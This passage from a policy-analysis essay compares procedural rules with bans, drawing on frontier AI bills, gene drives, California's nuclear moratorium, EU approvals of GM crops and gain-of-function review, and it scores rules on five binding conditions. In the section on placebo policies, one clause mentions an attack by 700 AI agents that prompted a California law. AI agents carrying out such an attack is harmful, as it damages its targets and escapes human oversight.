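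Another line of research treats weak rules as a way for governments to appear to act. Allan McConnell, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, calls these "placebo policies". Governments adopt them when the public expects more than the state can deliver and doing something is less politically risky than admitting this. His example is Britain's appointment of a "Drugs Tsar" in 1998. Some of the politicians in these cases behaved as he would predict. Washington's Democrats greatly overstated the scope of the warrant requirement they had passed. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, its sponsors announced "nation-leading protections" without mentioning that they had agreed to remove several of them.

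The placebo theory explains the publicity better than it explains the rules. California's legislators could have announced SB 53 without its penalties or whistleblower protections, but they kept both. NIH's guidelines were burdensome to follow, which a placebo would not be.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thinks that weak rules do harm. In *Against AI Half Measures*, he and three co-authors define half measures as policies too weak for the risk, and note that they are "often procedural in nature". They accept that audits and transparency are necessary, but object to adopting these alone, because companies turn them into box-checking and lawmakers come to believe they have done enough. They want outright bans on the most dangerous systems.

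Newsom used the same argument for the opposite purpose. He vetoed SB 1047 because it might give the public "a false sense of security", a phrase Hartzog had applied to half measures a year earlier. Both could be right about different laws, since any law that omits an important danger may reassure people too much.

If Hartzog is right that a weak law satisfies lawmakers, stronger laws should become rarer after one passes. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, who run a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, warned in *California SB 1047* (August 2024) that passing the weakened bill would let legislators ignore the need for more. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction could not be tested until SB 53, and the results are mixed. Hochul used SB 53 to replace New York's stronger text. In California, however, Newsom signed a further law within a year of SB 53, although it took an attack by 700 AI agents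 to prompt it.

### Opponents of bans who wanted stricter procedures

Some people preferred a procedural rule on its merits. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on gene drives, opposed the moratorium in 2016. He wanted the UN convention to require more openness instead, such as through a compulsory registry of gene drive research. When governments adopted neither, he told Scientific American that they "didn't do anything ruinous to either side. They didn't do anything productive either."

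In a later presentation for the European Parliament, *Briefing on Gene Drive Technology*, Esvelt (2020) proposed that scientists should publish their plans before experiments begin and should need a local community's sponsorship to register and proceed. This would make his registry an approval requirement, which is stricter than a disclosure duty. It would give residents a power to refuse that they don't have under the UN's 2018 text, which calls for consent "where appropriate".

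Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the same university, argued that a moratorium would block the research needed to decide "whether and how to proceed", such as work on drives that stay within a limited area. The Royal Society (2018) called a moratorium on research premature, and in 2025 scientists urged governments not to reject a tool before they could weigh its costs and benefits (Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, *Open letter on gene drive research*, 2025). These are good arguments against stopping laboratory work but weaker ones against a pause on release, since scientists can first study many of the risks in cages and computer models. The 2016 campaign asked for both, which made it easier for opponents to treat them as one proposal.

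IUCN's members adopted the case-by-case policy with 88% of the vote, according to *Innovation Wins* (2025), an account by Revive & Restore, a conservation group that funds biotechnology. The moratorium failed by a single vote at the same congress. Unless a great many members abstained, some must have voted for both, which suggests they did not treat a pause and a procedure as alternatives.

Anthropic had also proposed a stricter procedure than the one California adopted. Under its 2024 plan, companies would have written their own safety rules, but a company with poor rules would have been more likely to be held liable if a catastrophe followed. SB 53 let companies write their own rules without adding that liability. The case that Esvelt and Anthropic made for procedure can explain why governments chose it over a prohibition, but not why the rules they adopted lacked the community's right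 to refuse and the liability for a bad plan, the parts that would have burdened developers most.

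## When a procedural rule constrains as much as a ban

Three rules outside the four main cases help explain what makes a procedure constrain, because their results differ so much. Under a 1976 law, California has approved no new nuclear reactors. The European Union has approved one genetically modified (GM) crop for farming since its halt on approvals ended in 2004, and farmers stopped growing it within two years. An American review of risky virus research examined only three projects in its first five years.

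### California's nuclear law

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which would have barred new nuclear plants until there was a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The state's legislators had passed a milder alternative that would take effect only if voters rejected the initiative. Voters rejected it, and the alternative became law. The two set similar conditions, but Proposition 15 would have made California decide whether a disposal method was safe, while the law requires only that the federal government has approved a method and that the method exists.

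Building a large thermal power plant in California requires a certificate from the state's Energy Commission. Under the law as reproduced by LegalFix, the commission may not certify a nuclear plant until it finds that there is "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal" of high-level waste. It must then send the finding to the legislature, where either house can object within 100 legislative days. The law exempts four reactors by name, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. This is a directive moratorium built into an approval requirement, and it continues as long as nobody acts.

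Two utilities sued in 1978, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), with all nine justices agreeing on the result. Congress had reserved nuclear safety for the federal government and left the economics of electricity to the states, so a state moratorium based on safety would have been void. California argued that its reasons were economic because, without a disposal site, plants could run out of room for spent fuel and have to close, at a cost nobody could estimate. The justices accepted this argument. Proposition 15, the stricter text, had cited harm to Californians and their land, so it would probably have lost in court.

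The law's defenders argued that the case was pointless because other parts of the certification law would keep the utilities from building anyway. Justice Byron White replied that those parts mostly required companies to supply information, and that it was unreasonable to expect them to have "the same chilling effect on new construction as would a moratorium". The trial court had found that the disposal rule made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk". Planning a plant took 12 to 14 years, and one utility had spent at least $10 million before it gave notice of an application.

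The commission has never made the finding, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), so it has approved no reactors under the law. The federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for a permanent repository, but there still isn't one. A utility cannot meet the condition by spending more money or writing a better application.

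The law may not be the main reason that California has no new reactors. Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) quotes Ralph Cavanagh, one of the lawyers who defended the law in 1983, as saying that no utility in the state had shown "the slightest interest" in building more reactors, given their high cost. Elsewhere in the United States, utilities have completed only two reactors ordered after the 1970s, both in Georgia. But the trial court found in 1980 that the two Californian utilities would revive their plans if the law were struck down. The law probably stopped projects in its early years, but high costs would have stopped most of them later.

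A 2026 bill to loosen the law was narrowed in the legislature, much as proposed bans have been. Assembly member Lisa Calderon's AB 2647 would originally have exempted reactors with federally licensed designs. She turned it into a study days before its first committee hearing, according to a campaign group quoted by the Davis Vanguard (2026). The bill became law on 30 September and gives the Energy Commission until January 2028 to assess whether new reactors would be worth building (CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026)). Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that legislators now worry less about waste and more about meeting the state's clean energy goals. They could repeal the moratorium by an ordinary vote, but they have so far chosen to study the question.

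### The EU's halt on GM crops

The EU halted approvals of new GM crops without formally adopting a ban. From late 1998, five member states and the European Commission kept applications from reaching a final decision. The United States and other exporters complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the EU denied that any moratorium existed. In 2006, a WTO panel found that there had been one, at least from June 1999 to August 2003, and that it had caused undue delay (*Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, Office of the US Trade Representative). The panel treated the halt as a procedural decision to delay approvals, according to a summary in InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law.

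Approvals resumed in 2004 under stricter legislation. The European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation* explains the current steps. A company applies to one member state, whose regulator assesses the crop. If another state or the Commission objects, the European Food Safety Authority gives an opinion on the risks. The Commission then proposes a decision, and the member states vote on it by qualified majority, which requires the support of most states and most of the EU's population. If they deadlock twice, the Commission has to decide.

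Since 2004 the Commission has approved one crop for farming, the Amflora potato, which BASF developed for its industrial starch. The approval came in March 2010, and farmers had stopped growing the potato by 2012. In 2013, at Hungary's request, the General Court of the European Union annulled the approval because the Commission had relied on a new scientific opinion without showing it to the member states' committees. The court did not rule on whether the potato was dangerous. The court's *The General Court has annulled the Commission's decisions* (2013) explains that the votes had been very divided, so the result might have been different if the committees had seen the opinion.

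Pioneer's insect-resistant maize 1507 waited even longer. The company applied in 2001, and the food safety authority had given six favourable opinions by 2012. Pioneer sued the Commission twice for failing to act and won in September 2013. Commission officials said, in an explanation that EUbusiness republished, that the law obliged them to approve the maize if member states deadlocked. But the Commission was still drafting an approval three years later, according to GMWatch's *EU Commission wants to authorize three GM maize varieties for cultivation* (2016). *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (Guerrero, 2025) reports that in late 2025 the only GM crop approved for cultivation was MON810, a maize dating from 1998.

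MON810's approval was due to expire after ten years. Its maker, Monsanto, applied for renewal in 2007, and the Commission has not answered. Under EU law, the old approval stays valid until it does (Meunier, 2024, *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised*). The Commission's inaction therefore keeps MON810 in European fields while keeping another insect-resistant maize out. Farmers grew MON810 on about 70,000 hectares in 2024, nearly all in Spain, according to the French food safety agency ANSES.

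This record does not mean that the EU found GM crops too risky. Eight countries had banned MON810 by 2013, but the food safety authority found no scientific basis for any of the safety grounds they submitted. Since 2015 governments have been able to refuse a crop on other grounds, such as farming policy or land use, and 19 soon did. The EU approves many GM crops for import as food and animal feed after a similar assessment. It had approved 49 by late 2013, and in December 2025 it approved another and renewed three others. Growing GM crops attracts far more political opposition than importing them, so the same kind of procedure almost bans cultivation but only delays imports.

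In June 2026 the European Parliament approved rules that take some gene-edited plants out of this system. The rules will treat plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also produce much like ordinary crops, according to EU Transition Pathways, a Commission website. Herbicide-tolerant and insect-resistant plants do not qualify, so maize like 1507 still needs approval.

### The review of gain-of-function research

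In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread among mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review, in which a committee of federal officials would weigh a project's risks and benefits before NIH paid for it.

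The committee saw only the projects that NIH referred to it, and NIH made the final funding decision. By January 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two were the influenza projects that had started the controversy, and the committee cleared both. NIH did not refer a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance that paid for coronavirus experiments in Wuhan. It judged, perhaps correctly, that the work it was already funding was unlikely to create a virus of the kind the review covered.

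The low number may also mean that scientists had stopped proposing such experiments after a three-year pause and much bad publicity. The review would then have constrained them without rejecting any proposals. The figures don't show whether this happened, because nobody counted the experiments that scientists decided not to propose.

The White House published a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The government had gone from a pause to a review and back to a pause. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement policy, but the deadline passed without one. Under the order, researchers who broke the new rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would expand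 review by local committees, a separate layer of oversight.

### Five conditions

These histories suggest five conditions that make a procedural rule bind, each of which can be checked against a text:

1. **Nobody may use the technology until someone says yes.** The test is what happens if every official does nothing for a year. A new reactor in California stays illegal, but MON810 stays legal.
2. **The decider is independent of the user.** This has to include deciding which cases the rule covers. The virus committee was separate from the scientists, but NIH controlled what it saw.
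3. **The condition is hard to meet.** An applicant should not be able to satisfy it with paperwork alone, as the Forest Service could in *Methow Valley*.
4. **Outsiders can sue.** Hungary had Amflora's approval annulled, although the potato was no longer in the fields by then. Lawsuits also help applicants, as Pioneer's did on paper.
5. **A breach costs more than compliance.** If *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* the penalty and *G* what the user gains by breaking the rule, the rule deters only when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*.

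The first and third conditions matter most in the nuclear case. The fifth hardly arises there because nobody can build a reactor in secret, whereas police can search for a face without anyone noticing. This difference in visibility, rather than the wording of the rules, may explain part of the contrast.

Three cases chosen because their results differ cannot prove that the conditions cause those results, and other cases might not fit the pattern. American drug law meets most of the conditions, yet the Food and Drug Administration approves dozens of new drugs a year, because a company can meet the standard by running good trials. The law constrains companies heavily, since those trials take years, but it does not work as a ban. To stop a technology altogether, a condition has to depend on something the applicant cannot supply, such as a federal waste site or the consent of hostile governments.

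### Scoring the surviving rules

The table scores the main surviving rules on the five conditions, with 1 for yes, ½ for partly and 0 for no. The scores are judgments, and weighting the conditions equally is a simplification.

| Surviving rule | Needs a yes first | Independent decider | Hard condition | Outsiders can sue | Costly breach | Total | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
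| NIH guidelines, 1976, for funded research | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3½ | Harvard's insulin group moved its experiment to England |
| EU AI Act, live facial recognition | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 3½ | Italy left out searches for suspects, then began live use |
| Washington state, facial recognition | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No warrants reported in two years; one sheriff's office gave up the feature |
| UN decision on gene drives, 2018 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | No releases, but no drive was ready |
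| California's SB 53, frontier AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Companies published frameworks; no announced fines |

NIH gets half a point for independence because outside reviewers checked each application, but NIH also paid for the research and wanted it to succeed. Its condition was hard to meet because many experiments needed laboratories or weakened bacteria that hardly anyone had. The EU gets half a point each for lawsuits and penalties because both depend heavily on national law. SB 53 gets nothing for the cost of a breach because its maximum fine would rarely outweigh the value of releasing a model on time, even if the state caught every breach. Bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law could cost far more than the fine.

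The scores fall in roughly the same order as the effects in the last column. The EU's score is based largely on the text of its rule, and the first annual reports on authorisations could show that the score is too high.

Gene drives fit the scale worst. The UN decision scores ½, yet there have been no releases, which is the result a complete ban would aim for. The scale doesn't account for the science being unfinished, so judging the decision by its results so far would greatly overrate it. The nuclear law raises the same problem at the other end of the scale, since high costs may explain much of its perfect record.

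The same scoring also applies to texts that legislators weakened. Washington's House bill would have scored about 4, because elected councils could have refused a system and people could have gone to court. Removing those clauses lowered the score by three points. SB 1047 as passed would have scored only about 1½. Its penalties were large, but they applied only after harm or an imminent danger, and developers would still have decided whether a release was reasonable. Judged by these conditions, the frontier AI bills had less binding force to lose than the attention they received suggests.

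NIH's guidelines can be compared over time, with the same laboratories and penalty throughout. The relaxations of 1978 to 1981 cut the score for most work with the standard bacterium from 3½ to 0, and the rule stopped affecting most researchers. But confidence in the safety of the research was growing over the same years, so scientists and officials had less reason to want a rule that constrained anyone.
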